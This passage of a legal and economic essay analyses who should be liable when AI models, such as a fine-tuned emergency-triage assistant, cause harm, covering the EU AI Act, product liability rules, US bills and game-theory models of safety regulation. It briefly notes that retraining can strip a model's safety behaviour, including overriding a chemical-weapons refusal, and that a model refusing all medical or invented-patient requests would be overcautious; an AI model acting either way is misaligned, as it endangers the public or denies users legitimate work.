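European regulators must similarly decide who has to meet the AI Act's duties after somebody changes a product. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. In Hacker and Holweg's example, a personnel department that runs a few job candidates through ChatGPT immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results.

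A "substantial modification" is a change that the original provider's safety assessment did not cover and that affects either the system's compliance with the Act or its intended purpose. After such a change, the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system. It must normally cooperate with the new provider and share information, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

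The Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses, so the software firm is the provider of the assistant from the start. It is less certain whether retraining the model also makes the firm the model's provider, because Article 25 mentions only high-risk systems. According to the Act's preamble, when someone modifies a general-purpose model, the resulting duties should be limited to the modification. That passage could be read as covering only the original developer. Hacker and Holweg reject this reading, since the original developer often will not know about the change. If the passage didn't cover other firms, a firm could retrain a leading model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result.

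The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, proposed a threshold under which a firm would become a model's new provider if its modification used at least a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the most powerful models, a firm would also become the provider if the original training and the modification together crossed 10²⁵ operations for the first time, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

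Suppose that training a model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A firm would have to use another 10²⁴, a third as much, to become its provider. Retraining the model on a hospital's records might take 10²⁰, ten thousand times less. The rule is easy to apply and would affect almost no small firms. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* notes that the AI Office expected very few of them to qualify as providers. But the amount of computing power used is a poor guide to whether a change is dangerous.

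### Small changes with large effects

Recent experiments give good reason to doubt that a small amount of retraining is safe. Shen, Wu and Yu found weaker safety behaviour after medical fine-tuning, as did *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. Hacker and Holweg cite work on "emergent misalignment", in which even minimal fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. These changes can be unintentional, and according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, legitimate improvements can also increase risk.

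Given these results, a developer that lets customers retrain its model can hardly call the general danger unforeseeable. It can't predict which customer's records will cause trouble, but it can warn all of them and recommend tests before and after retraining. The software firm can foresee the danger just as well, and it has access to the retrained model. Foreseeability alone therefore doesn't settle which of them should answer for the harm. The better guide is who could have discovered the change before the assistant reached a patient.

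Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add a check for new risks, which they call "compute and consequence scanning". The firm that changes a model would consider what could go wrong and who could be hurt. If it finds a major new risk, it becomes the provider, however little computing power it used. Instructions and document retrieval would rarely count as substantial modifications because they leave the model itself unchanged, though an instruction to produce hate speech would count. Training on feedback about the model's answers usually would too, and a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one would be a new model.

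This is better than counting operations, but it depends heavily on what the firm thinks to look for. Hacker and Holweg say that training on well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concern, but that training on biased data does. Ordinary medical records also look harmless, so the software firm in Variant D could complete its scan in good faith and miss the loss of caution. Hacker and Holweg also considered treating every fine-tune as substantial unless tests showed that the risks had not changed. They thought this too burdensome for many firms, but the burden seems justified for a tool that sorts emergency patients.

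### Does a new provider also become the manufacturer?

Under the EU's new product liability directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as its manufacturer. That person can avoid liability by showing that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. Hacker and Holweg argue that the directive should borrow the AI Act's definition of substantial modification, so that a firm that becomes a provider under the Act also becomes a manufacturer under the directive. If courts agreed and also adopted the one-third threshold on its own, almost no firm that fine-tunes a model would count as its new manufacturer.

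This would hardly affect the man with the clot, because the software firm is the manufacturer of the assistant anyway, but it matters more to the developer. Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a modification if it authorises or consents to it. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service, and runs the training on its own computers, has arguably consented. If so, it could not escape liability merely by showing that the defect appeared after it first supplied the model. It could still use the component maker's defence if the fault was attributable to the assistant's design, but European courts have yet to decide how these rules interact.

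Hacker and Holweg would divide liability between the two companies by causation. If only the altered model produces the harmful output, the company that altered it would be liable. A court might test this by running the original model on the same facts. If the original model and the alteration both contributed, both companies may be jointly and severally liable.

### Should downstream developers have duties of their own?

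Compensation comes after the injury, so some researchers want rules that apply earlier. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* considers imposing duties directly on "downstream developers", meaning anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's model. They might have to test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities or report incidents. The main argument is that rules for the original developer are of limited use if a customer can undo the results. For example, a developer may train its model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and another firm may then retrain the model and override the refusal.

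Direct duties on downstream developers would also be expensive. These developers range from individuals to large corporations, work all over the world, and are growing in number. A single set of rules would suit few of them, and compliance would cost small firms proportionately more. Some could not comply well because they lack the necessary access to the original model or information about it.

The alternative is to make the original developer responsible for reducing the risk, for instance by limiting how customers may alter its model. Regulators would then have only a few companies to supervise. But no developer can anticipate every modification, and a cautious one might ban useful changes. If the developer's safeguards failed, regulators might have no power over the firm that caused the problem.

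The paper recommends voluntary guidance for original and downstream developers, requirements that original developers reduce the risks of modification, and targeted duties for downstream developers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Triage is a good candidate for targeted duties because a hospital supplier is easier to find than an anonymous hobbyist. The supplier also already has to document and test its product under the AI Act, so retesting a retrained model would add relatively little work.

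### Deliberate misuse: the case for negligence

When someone deliberately uses a model to do harm, the law can make the developer pay only if it was careless (negligence) or regardless of how careful it was (strict liability). Ramakrishnan prefers negligence. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner becomes able to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would owe the victim for the theft simply because it had released a model that teaches programming well.

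His main objection is that the developer receives only part of a model's benefits but would have to pay for all of its harms. Suppose a feature earns a developer $2 million, is worth another $10 million to its users and the public, and leads to $3 million in losses from misuse. Society is $9 million better off with the feature. Under strict liability, the developer loses $1 million on it and has reason to remove it. Under negligence, releasing the feature is reasonable if no affordable precaution would have prevented the losses, so the developer keeps it. The victims then bear the $3 million themselves, unless they can recover it from the people who misused the model.

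The opposing view has supporters in both law and economics. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI. He would reward the wider benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, and keep the cost of harm on the company that creates the risk. Steven Shavell, a legal economist, argues that strict liability combined with subsidies controls the scale of a risky activity better than negligence does. In the example, a subsidy of more than $1 million would persuade the developer to keep the feature, and the victims would be compensated.

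Ramakrishnan replies that no government could price the benefits of a general-purpose model across so many uses. A general subsidy wouldn't solve the problem either, because the developer would still save money by blocking the particular feature. The subsidy would have to be for that feature, in the circumstances where it does good. This is a strong practical answer, but it doesn't answer the victims' complaint, since they are in effect bearing losses so that other people can benefit.

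A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Existing law offers little support for this, because courts have generally applied strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them. Ramakrishnan also doubts that anyone can say which capabilities qualify. A model that attacks infrastructure on its own may be abnormally dangerous, but a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code is harder to classify, because defenders need that ability as much as attackers do. His objection is weaker if a legislature names a few extreme capabilities and leaves everything else to negligence. With those capabilities, a careful developer could also do the most damage, and a mistake would hurt victims most.

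Under a negligence rule, a developer could still be liable for misuse if it entrusted a dangerous model to someone it had reason to distrust, or failed to install readily available monitoring. Ramakrishnan rejects the view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that developers should never answer for misuse. Other companies' precautions help show what is reasonable. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, and OpenAI lets customers verify their identity to use its models for high-risk cybersecurity work. Courts can dismiss weak cases early by ruling that no duty existed, as they have done for car dealers accused of not checking whether buyers held a driving licence.

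Victims of misuse would have difficulty proving that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, but a model that a criminal misuses has often worked as intended. The victim would then have to show which precaution the developer should have taken and that it would have stopped the crime.

### The White House framework of March 2026

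On 20 March 2026 the White House published legislative recommendations, one of which would stop states from penalising developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models" (Kraus, 2026, *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*). Congress would have to pass a law for this to take effect. Even then, states could still enforce "laws of general applicability", including laws against fraud and laws that protect consumers and children.

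Kraus points out that the last phrase is ambiguous. It may cover only laws that were not written with AI in mind. Negligence and product liability law seem to qualify, so a court might let an injured person sue a developer under ordinary tort law while striking down a state's special AI liability statute. It is also unclear whether damages paid to a victim are a penalty, and whether a customer's carelessness is "unlawful conduct" in the way that fraud is. If carelessness does count, the clause could protect the developer in Variant D as well as Variant E.

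The most developed objection comes from Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. She accepts that companies are generally not liable for what others do with a lawful product. But a chatbot's output depends on both its design and what the user types, so it is hard to separate bad design from user misconduct. A state law that requires specific crisis-prevention measures, as California's law on companion chatbots does, would probably survive a legal challenge. A developer could more easily challenge a broader duty to keep monitoring users and adapting safeguards, by arguing that it penalizes the developer for what users did. Tran expects states to respond with narrower laws, which she says might be sharper but might also limit what states can do about new harms.

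### Rival proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed differing rules. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers under federal law on principles drawn from product liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would create a duty of care for chatbot developers. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

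Senate leaders were meanwhile negotiating a separate bill. According to a Reuters report relayed in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. Such a duty concerns biological or nuclear threats, so it would not help a patient whom a triage assistant sent home.

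Other proposals would expand liability. A bipartisan group of senators wants both the makers and the users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. On 7 October, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

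None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. According to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), the bills they are preparing cover company liability, among other subjects. The new majority makes the White House clause less likely to pass as written, although a Democratic bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

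### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that produce its output, so that anyone can download and run it. Unlike developers that host their models, they cannot monitor, update or switch off the copies in circulation. They can release a better version, but nobody has to install it. Their terms may forbid dangerous changes, but they will rarely learn that somebody has made one.

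The decision to publish is therefore the developer's last effective precaution, and a court judging its care should focus on what it knew and had tested by then. The developer should not be liable for failing to monitor copies it cannot see, but it might be liable if it published a model after finding that a few hours of ordinary retraining removed a safeguard against serious harm. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer can also take intermediate steps, such as giving the weights only to trusted researchers and companies, or giving defenders of critical systems early access.

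A court should also count the benefits of open release. Independent researchers can study the model, users can keep their data on their own computers, and a few large companies have less power over the market. If models with the same dangerous ability are already available, publishing another adds less risk. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence standard suits these judgments.

The EU directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software does not cover every model with public weights. The preamble describes such software as openly shared and free to use, modify and redistribute, so a model whose licence bans some uses may not qualify. The exemption also protects only the non-commercial supplier. If the software firm builds its assistant on a free university model, the firm is liable for a defect in that model and cannot claim against the university under the directive. The exemption therefore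 leaves an injured patient worse off only if the firm cannot pay.

### The retrained assistant and the forged letters

Variant D closely resembles an example of Ramakrishnan's, in which a university carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient is misdiagnosed. He would hold the university liable but not the developer, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. On that view, the software firm would be liable for the man's injury because it retrained the model and failed to check what had changed.

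If the developer had warned customers that medical retraining can remove a model's caution, and had told them how to test for this, it took reasonable care and the software firm is responsible for its own failure. If the developer knew of the problem and didn't warn customers, its silence was careless because retraining could remove that caution, which is what happened here. The firm's carelessness would therefore not be a superseding cause, and the developer could be liable for failing to warn, as the grinder's manufacturer could be in *Liriano*.

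A developer that runs the retraining on its own computers should do more than warn. At little cost, it could test the model on the same emergency cases before and after each job and report any large change to the customer. Even a crude test would catch a loss of caution as large as the worst one in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. The developer of a downloadable model could only publish the test and urge people to run it.

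In Variant E, the insurer has a weak claim against the developer. Its loss is purely financial, and American negligence law imposes a duty to prevent such losses only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan would widen that duty for models that themselves behave like wrongdoers, such as a sales agent that defrauds a customer. But if the fraudster entered invented symptoms as though they were real, the assistant only drafted a letter and the lie was entirely the fraudster's. Colorado's limit to intended uses would also favor the developer in the discrimination cases it governs.

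The insurer would have a better argument if the fraudster had openly asked for a fake injury report and the model had written one. But teachers need invented patients for medical students, and a model that refused every such request would be less useful to them. So the developer would still need a reason to suspect fraud, such as complaints from insurers or many nearly identical reports from one account.

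The software firm and the hospital are better placed to stop the fraud. They decide who can log in, and they could let the assistant write medical letters only for patients with existing records. If the fraudster got in with an employee's stolen password, a court would examine the firm's and the hospital's security before the model. If he had downloaded an open model and run it at home, neither of them would have been involved, and the insurer could best protect itself by confirming each report with the hospital named on it.

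## How would upstream liability change what companies do?

Liability compensates people after an accident and also affects what companies do beforehand. A developer that expects to pay damages when its model misses a blood clot has a reason to test for that mistake, to charge medical customers more, or to stop serving them. Economists judge liability rules largely by these responses.

### Putting the cost on whoever can prevent the harm

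Steven Shavell, the legal economist who favours strict liability combined with subsidies, helped to develop the economic analysis of accidents, which aims to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions. A precaution is worthwhile only if it costs less than the harm it prevents, as when a company spends $100,000 to prevent $400,000 of harm. When one party can prevent an accident much more cheaply than anyone else, the simplest rule is to make that party pay for the harm. It then has a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, and no judge has to work out which those are.

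This rule gives different answers for different variants of the triage example. Suppose 50 software firms use the model from Variant A. The developer could correct the model's blind spot with further training for $200,000. Otherwise, each firm would need to write and test its own safety rule for $30,000, a total of $1.5 million. The developer should therefore bear the cost. In Variant B, the software firm should pay, because it can delete its own instruction in an afternoon.

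*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) applies the same idea to legislation and argues that a policy works best when it targets the actor best placed to prevent the harm. That is good advice when there is one such actor, but in hospital triage there are often several, and some may have very little money.

### When two companies must take care

Suppose the assistant causes $1 million of harm a year. The developer could test the model on emergency cases, and the software firm could add a check that catches implausibly low scores. Each precaution would cost $250,000 a year and prevent $400,000 of harm. Both are worth taking, because together they would cut the total cost from $1 million to $700,000 ($500,000 for the precautions and $200,000 of remaining harm).

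If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it will test the model, since spending $250,000 saves it $400,000. The software firm will do nothing, because it pays nothing either way, and the total cost will be $850,000. If the software firm has to pay for all the harm instead, it will take precautions and the developer will do nothing.

Splitting liability equally works worse in this example, although it looks fairer. Each company would have to spend $250,000 on its precaution to save only $200,000, because the other half of the benefit would go to the other company. Neither would take its precaution, and the total cost would stay at $1 million.

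A negligence rule does better. If the developer has tested the model and the software firm has added no check, the firm alone owes the $600,000 of harm that still occurs. It could have avoided that liability by spending $250,000 on a check. The developer faces the same choice, so both take care and total cost falls to its minimum of $700,000. This is a standard result in the economics of accidents, but it depends on the court knowing what each company should have done and what it did. Under this rule, patients still bear the last $200,000 of harm, because neither company was careless.

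The same reasoning applies when companies that are jointly and severally liable divide a loss. Equal shares would weaken both companies' incentives, while shares based on what each company failed to do would come closer to the negligence result.

### When the company at fault cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up with $100,000 in assets sells a triage assistant that has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million accident, and a $50,000 precaution would cut the chance to 1%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $100,000 of expected harm. But the start-up would go bankrupt after paying $100,000, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $1,000, and it has no financial reason to take it.

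If the law makes the developer pay whatever the start-up can't, the developer saves about $99,000 when the start-up takes the precaution. So it has a reason to insist on the precaution, pay for it, or refuse customers who lack adequate insurance. An insurer would have a similar reason to check how the start-up works before setting a premium.

Economists disagree about how often a manufacturer should have to pay the damages its customers can't. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, summarise a theoretical paper by Hay and Spier on products whose insolvent buyers may injure third parties. Making the manufacturer pay the remainder is sometimes the best rule, but making only the buyer liable may be better when buyers differ or know things about themselves that the manufacturer does not. One likely reason is that a developer that can't tell careful hospital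 suppliers from careless ones would charge them all for the risk, and the careful ones might stop buying. This objection is weaker for a developer that hosts its model and can ask medical customers for evidence of testing and insurance.

### What happens when a rule targets only the integrator?

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), researchers at Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, studied how a safety rule for one of two companies changes what the other does. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in July 2026, according to Yildirim (2026) in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*.

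The analysis uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people will do. A regulator first announces minimum safety standards, or "floors". The developer then chooses how much effort to put into the model's safety, and the integrator decides how much to add before selling the product. Safer products bring in more revenue, which the two companies share. If either company walks away, there is no product and both earn nothing.

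The simplest version covers only safety. To illustrate the paper's formulas, suppose the safety of the finished product equals the developer's effort plus the integrator's. Total revenue is 4 for each unit of safety, and the companies split it equally, so each receives 2 per unit. Each company's cost is the square of its own effort, so every additional step costs more than the last.

Without regulation, each company contributes 1, because raising its contribution to 1.5 would add 1 to its revenue but 1.25 to its costs. Safety is therefore 2, and each company makes a profit of 3, from revenue of 4 and costs of 1.

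Now suppose the regulator requires the integrator to sell a product with safety of at least 1.9, slightly less than the market already provides. The developer knows that the integrator must reach 1.9 or leave the market. If the developer contributes nothing, the integrator has to reach 1.9 alone, at a cost of 1.9² = 3.61. Its revenue is 3.8, so it still makes a profit of 0.19 and stays in business. The developer earns 3.8 with no costs, and the rule has lowered safety from 2 to 1.9.

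| Floors | Developer's effort | Integrator's effort | Final safety | Developer earns | Integrator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.9 on the finished product | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| 1.1 on the developer | 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.99 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1.9 on the finished product | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.55 | 1.84 |
| 1.1 on the developer, 2.2 on the finished product | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

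In this example, a floor on the finished product alone reduces safety if it is between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. A floor of 2 or above can't reduce safety, because it requires at least the level reached without a rule. A floor of 2.5, for example, would raise safety to 2.5. The developer would contribute only about 0.26, just enough to keep the integrator in business, and the integrator would earn nothing. A strict rule on integrators can therefore make products safer, but most of the cost falls on them, and a small extra expense could drive them out of the market.

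A weak floor on the developer does not solve the problem. With floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1.9 on the finished product, the developer cuts its effort to 0.5 and safety falls to 1.9, as it did with the single floor. Floors of 1.1 and 2.2 raise safety to 2.2, and each company earns 3.19, more than it earned without regulation.

A legal restriction could leave both companies richer. Each company receives only half of the revenue that its own effort generates, so without a restriction it does too little. They would do best together if each contributed 2, which would raise safety to 4 and let each earn 4. They could promise each other to do this, but the integrator moves last and would earn more by cutting its effort to 1. The developer can foresee that, so it has no reason to keep its own promise. Floors on both companies make the promises enforceable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that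 this may help explain why companies sometimes call for regulation of their own industry.

These results do not depend on an equal split of revenue. For the version with safety alone, they proved that some floor on the integrator backfires under any revenue split that gives each company a share. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the developer's share is larger. For the full model, which also includes performance, meaning how well the product does its job, they proved the same for cases in which companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation.

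### Does the result apply to liability?

Laufer acknowledges in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article for Fast Company Middle East, that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits, taxes or something else. Applying the result to lawsuits is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on several assumptions.

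The model's most important assumption is that customers pay more for safer products, so companies invest in safety even without regulation. If hospitals can't tell a safe triage assistant from a dangerous one, they won't pay extra for safety, and the companies may invest very little in it. The developer would then have little voluntary effort to withdraw, and even a weak rule on the integrator would probably improve safety. The risk that such a rule backfires is greatest in markets that already reward safety fairly well.

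The model also assumes that either company's effort can replace the other's. Laufer's article gives a more realistic example, in which one company makes a general-purpose AI model and another uses it to summarise doctors' notes. The second company can check the summaries with clinicians, but can't easily identify weaknesses inherited from the AI model. If it could not make up for the developer's neglect at a reasonable cost, it would leave the market, and the developer would lose its share of the revenue. The developer's temptation to free-ride is therefore weaker for faults that only it can fix than for faults that an integrator can fix, such as the missed clot.

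Integrators in the model can only add safety. Variants B and D fall outside it because the software firm makes a sound AI model more dangerous. In those cases, a rule that led the developer to do more would help only if the extra work made the AI model's caution harder to remove.

Liability also works differently from a minimum standard. Suppose there is no minimum standard, but each extra unit of safety saves the liable company 1 in expected damages. If only the integrator is liable, an extra unit is worth 3 to it instead of 2, so it increases its effort from 1 to 1.5. The developer's incentives are unchanged, so it still contributes 1, and total safety rises to 2.5. The rule does not backfire, because the integrator would not make up the difference if the developer did less.

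Making only the developer liable gives the same total safety, 2.5. If the companies split the damages equally, each contributes 1.25. Safety is still 2.5, but their combined costs fall from 3.25 to 3.125 because neither has to do the most expensive work. The equal split did badly in the earlier example because each precaution there had to be taken in full or not at all.

Liability works more like a safety floor when it drops sharply once a product meets a legal standard. If a court would find the software firm careless whenever safety fell below 1.9, and the damages would ruin it, the firm would make up any shortfall and the developer could again contribute nothing. That outcome is therefore more likely under a negligence rule that courts apply only to integrators than under strict liability whose cost falls steadily as the product gets safer. Courts could make it less likely by judging the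 developer's own care separately, just as the example sets a separate floor of 1.1 for the developer.

Laufer argues that debates about which single actor is best placed to prevent harm overlook how a rule for one company changes what the others do. He compares this to a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks. This is a fair criticism of laws that regulate only integrators, but it doesn't mean developers should answer for every harm, since the best results in the model come from requiring something of both developers and integrators.

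For most models, the EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a minimum standard for the integrator alone than for both companies, because the developer mainly has to supply documentation. By contrast, the new product liability directive makes the developer of a defective model liable too.

### Can contracts undo the legal rule?

A developer and an integrator can agree on who will ultimately bear a loss, regardless of who must legally pay the victim. One way is an indemnity, in which one company promises to cover another's liability. Suppliers of business software commonly cap what they owe a customer, for instance at a year's fees. A supplier may also forbid certain uses, and a customer who ignores the ban breaks the contract and may lose any protection it offered.

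The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, companies would reach the efficient arrangement no matter which of them the law held liable. Suppose a software firm expects to pay $400,000 a year for errors that the developer could prevent for $200,000. The firm could offer the developer $300,000 to fix the model, and both would be $100,000 better off. If the law had held the developer liable instead, the developer would have fixed the model anyway, so the legal rule would affect only which company ended up richer.

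Bargaining is costly in practice. Suppose 50 software firms use the same faulty model, which would take $200,000 to repair. If each firm could write its own safety rule for $30,000, none would offer more than that toward the repair. At least seven would have to contribute, and each would prefer that the others pay. The developer could avoid this problem by selling a corrected medical version at a higher price, but many small firms buy access on standard terms and never negotiate.

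Neither company can easily check that the other has kept its word. The software firm can't see how thoroughly the developer tested the model, and the developer can't see how the assistant works in every hospital. In a June 2025 revision of their paper, Laufer and colleagues tested whether negotiating over revenue would stop safety floors from backfiring. They simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares under three ways of settling on a share, such as maximising the companies' combined earnings. In all three cases, at least one combination of floors still made the product less safe. Changing how the companies divide the money does not commit either of them to a particular amount of work.

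A more detailed contract could do that. The developer might promise that its model will recognise 95% of the emergencies in an agreed set of test cases, and the software firm might promise to keep certain warnings on the nurse's screen, with penalties for whichever company breaks its promise. Such a contract would have the same effect as floors on both companies. A large hospital group might be able to insist on one, but a small software firm probably could not.

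Contracts can also weaken a good legal rule. Suppose the law makes the developer pay for a defective model, but the developer's terms require a well-insured integrator to reimburse it. When the model misses a clot, the developer pays the patient and the integrator repays the developer. Apart from the damage to its reputation, the developer has little more reason to fix the model than if the law had made only the integrator liable. This reasoning supports Colorado's decision to void some indemnities in discrimination cases. An indemnity from an integrator with no money leaves the developer's incentives largely intact, because the developer can't collect on it.

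None of these agreements binds the patient, who never signed them. Even if the developer's terms cap its liability to customers at $10,000, he can claim the full amount the developer owes him, and the companies can dispute the contract between themselves afterwards.

### When suppliers leave the market

A supplier that faces too much liability can also stop selling. This happened to American makers of medical implants in the 1990s.

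Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. Its implant went on sale with government approval in 1983 and surgeons liked it, but some years later they began to find that it was breaking up and damaging bone. In January 1990 the Food and Drug Administration told Vitek to warn surgeons against using more of the implants. Vitek went bankrupt that June, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer.

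According to Galasso and Luo, 1,605 patients and spouses in more than 40 states joined 651 lawsuits against DuPont. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company's total sales for this use were a few thousand dollars. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, or roughly $25,000 per plaintiff. Meanwhile, women with silicone breast implants were suing the companies that had supplied the silicone.

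DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, as did Dow Chemical and Dow Corning in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and the main reason they gave was fear of lawsuits. The decision cost these companies very little, since sales of polymers for implants were worth about 0.005% of their sales to other industries. Many of the suppliers that stayed demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had the insurance and assets to honour them.

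Liability can lead a supplier to raise its price or leave a market. Suppose a material costs almost nothing to produce, its supplier has no competitors, and the most that implant makers will pay for a unit is spread evenly between zero and $1. The supplier earns most by charging 50 cents, and half of the implant makers buy. If lawsuits will cost it an average of 40 cents a unit, its most profitable price rises to 70 cents and only 30% buy. If lawsuits will cost more than $1 a unit, no implant maker will pay enough to cover them, so the supplier stops selling to implant makers but supplies other customers, such as carmakers, as before.

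To measure the effect, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants to separate the effect of losing materials from the effect of those products' failures. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The fall was larger among American companies than among foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This supports the explanation that the loss of materials caused the fall, because a general loss of public confidence in implants would have affected both groups. They estimate that the loss from devices companies never developed was at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not subtract the benefit of any injuries that the caution prevented, so the figure is not the net cost of liability.

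Polymer patents did not fall by a comparable amount, even at DuPont. The suppliers' own research was safe because it served many other markets. The companies and patients that depended on implants bore nearly all the damage.

### What Congress did about it

Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, which became law on 13 August that year. The Domestic Policy Council's *Statement of the President* (1998), a draft of President Clinton's signing statement, noted that courts had never found these suppliers liable. The suppliers feared that defending lawsuits would cost far more than they could earn from the materials.

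According to *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*, by the insurer Medmarc, a supplier is liable for harm from an implant only if it acted as the implant's manufacturer or seller, or if its material failed to meet the requirements in its contract. The Act also gives suppliers a quick procedure for getting out of lawsuits. It overrides state law but does not cover the silicone in silicone gel breast implants (Walter and Richards, 1999, *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*).

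Suppliers did not come back immediately. A year later, Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement. Galasso and Luo found that implant patents recovered gradually, beginning four or five years after the Act. They describe this evidence as illustrative, and the industry was changing in other ways at the time.

The quick procedure may have been as important as the exemption. DuPont already had the component parts rule as a defence, and it won at trial. But the rule did not reassure suppliers, because using it meant spending millions of dollars in court. A defence that depends on a long factual inquiry protects a supplier much less than its success rate suggests.

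### Would model developers leave too?

Galasso and Luo write that the same thing could happen in artificial intelligence. They expect suppliers of general-purpose inputs to withdraw from risky markets when harm is hard to predict and many customers are small companies that would go bankrupt if sued. Both conditions apply to medical software built on foundation models.

Other facts make a mass withdrawal less likely. A polymer maker earned five cents from each jaw implant, whereas a developer earns money from a triage assistant every time a nurse uses it. Health care is also a large potential market. Polymer suppliers found it hard to charge implant makers more than other customers, partly because implant makers could buy the same material second-hand. A developer that hosts its model can charge medical customers more, record what they do and require them to carry insurance.

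Instead of withdrawing completely, a developer could ban medical uses in its terms and continue to sell to everyone, which would reduce its responsibility on paper while medical firms quietly kept using its models. It could also make its models refuse medical questions. Some software firms would then turn to models that anyone can download, whose developers may have less money to pay damages. Patients could end up with a less reliable product and nobody upstream to sue.

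The evidence on liability and innovation is more mixed than the implant story suggests. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies, including one of their own, that found more research or patenting, on average, where companies or doctors faced more liability. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to invent safer products. A newer study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2026), examined lawsuits against leading makers of medical devices. It found that both the companies being sued and their competitors introduced fewer new products in the categories that attracted lawsuits, but it found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting. Lawsuits over a faulty product usually seem to have a local effect, but the effect can spread much further when they reach a supplier that the whole industry shares, such as a leading model developer.

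Congress could write a similar exemption for model developers, but the comparison with polymers has limits. DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer beyond passing on the scientific literature about known reactions, which it often did. A model's developer can do a great deal to improve how well the model recognises an emergency. An exemption would remove much of the developer's reason to do so, and only the integrator would again have to meet a standard.

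The exception for materials that fail to meet the contract would also apply less often. A buyer can specify the purity of a polymer and test a sample, but many contracts for access to a model promise nothing about its accuracy on any particular task. The developer in Variant A might therefore have kept every promise it made. An exemption would make more sense if the developer had to earn it, for example by testing the model on medical cases, giving customers the results and correcting serious faults. A judge could then decide whether to dismiss the developer from a lawsuit early by checking a few documents. Developers would know in advance what they had to do, and patients could still sue those that had not done it.

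### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan's worry that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their own models applies even to a well-designed negligence rule. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a fault that would cause $1 million of harm. A test that would reveal the fault costs $50,000, and repairing it costs $300,000. If the developer runs the test and repairs any fault it finds, its expected cost is $50,000 plus 20% of $300,000, or $110,000. Without the test, the expected harm is $200,000, so the test is worthwhile.

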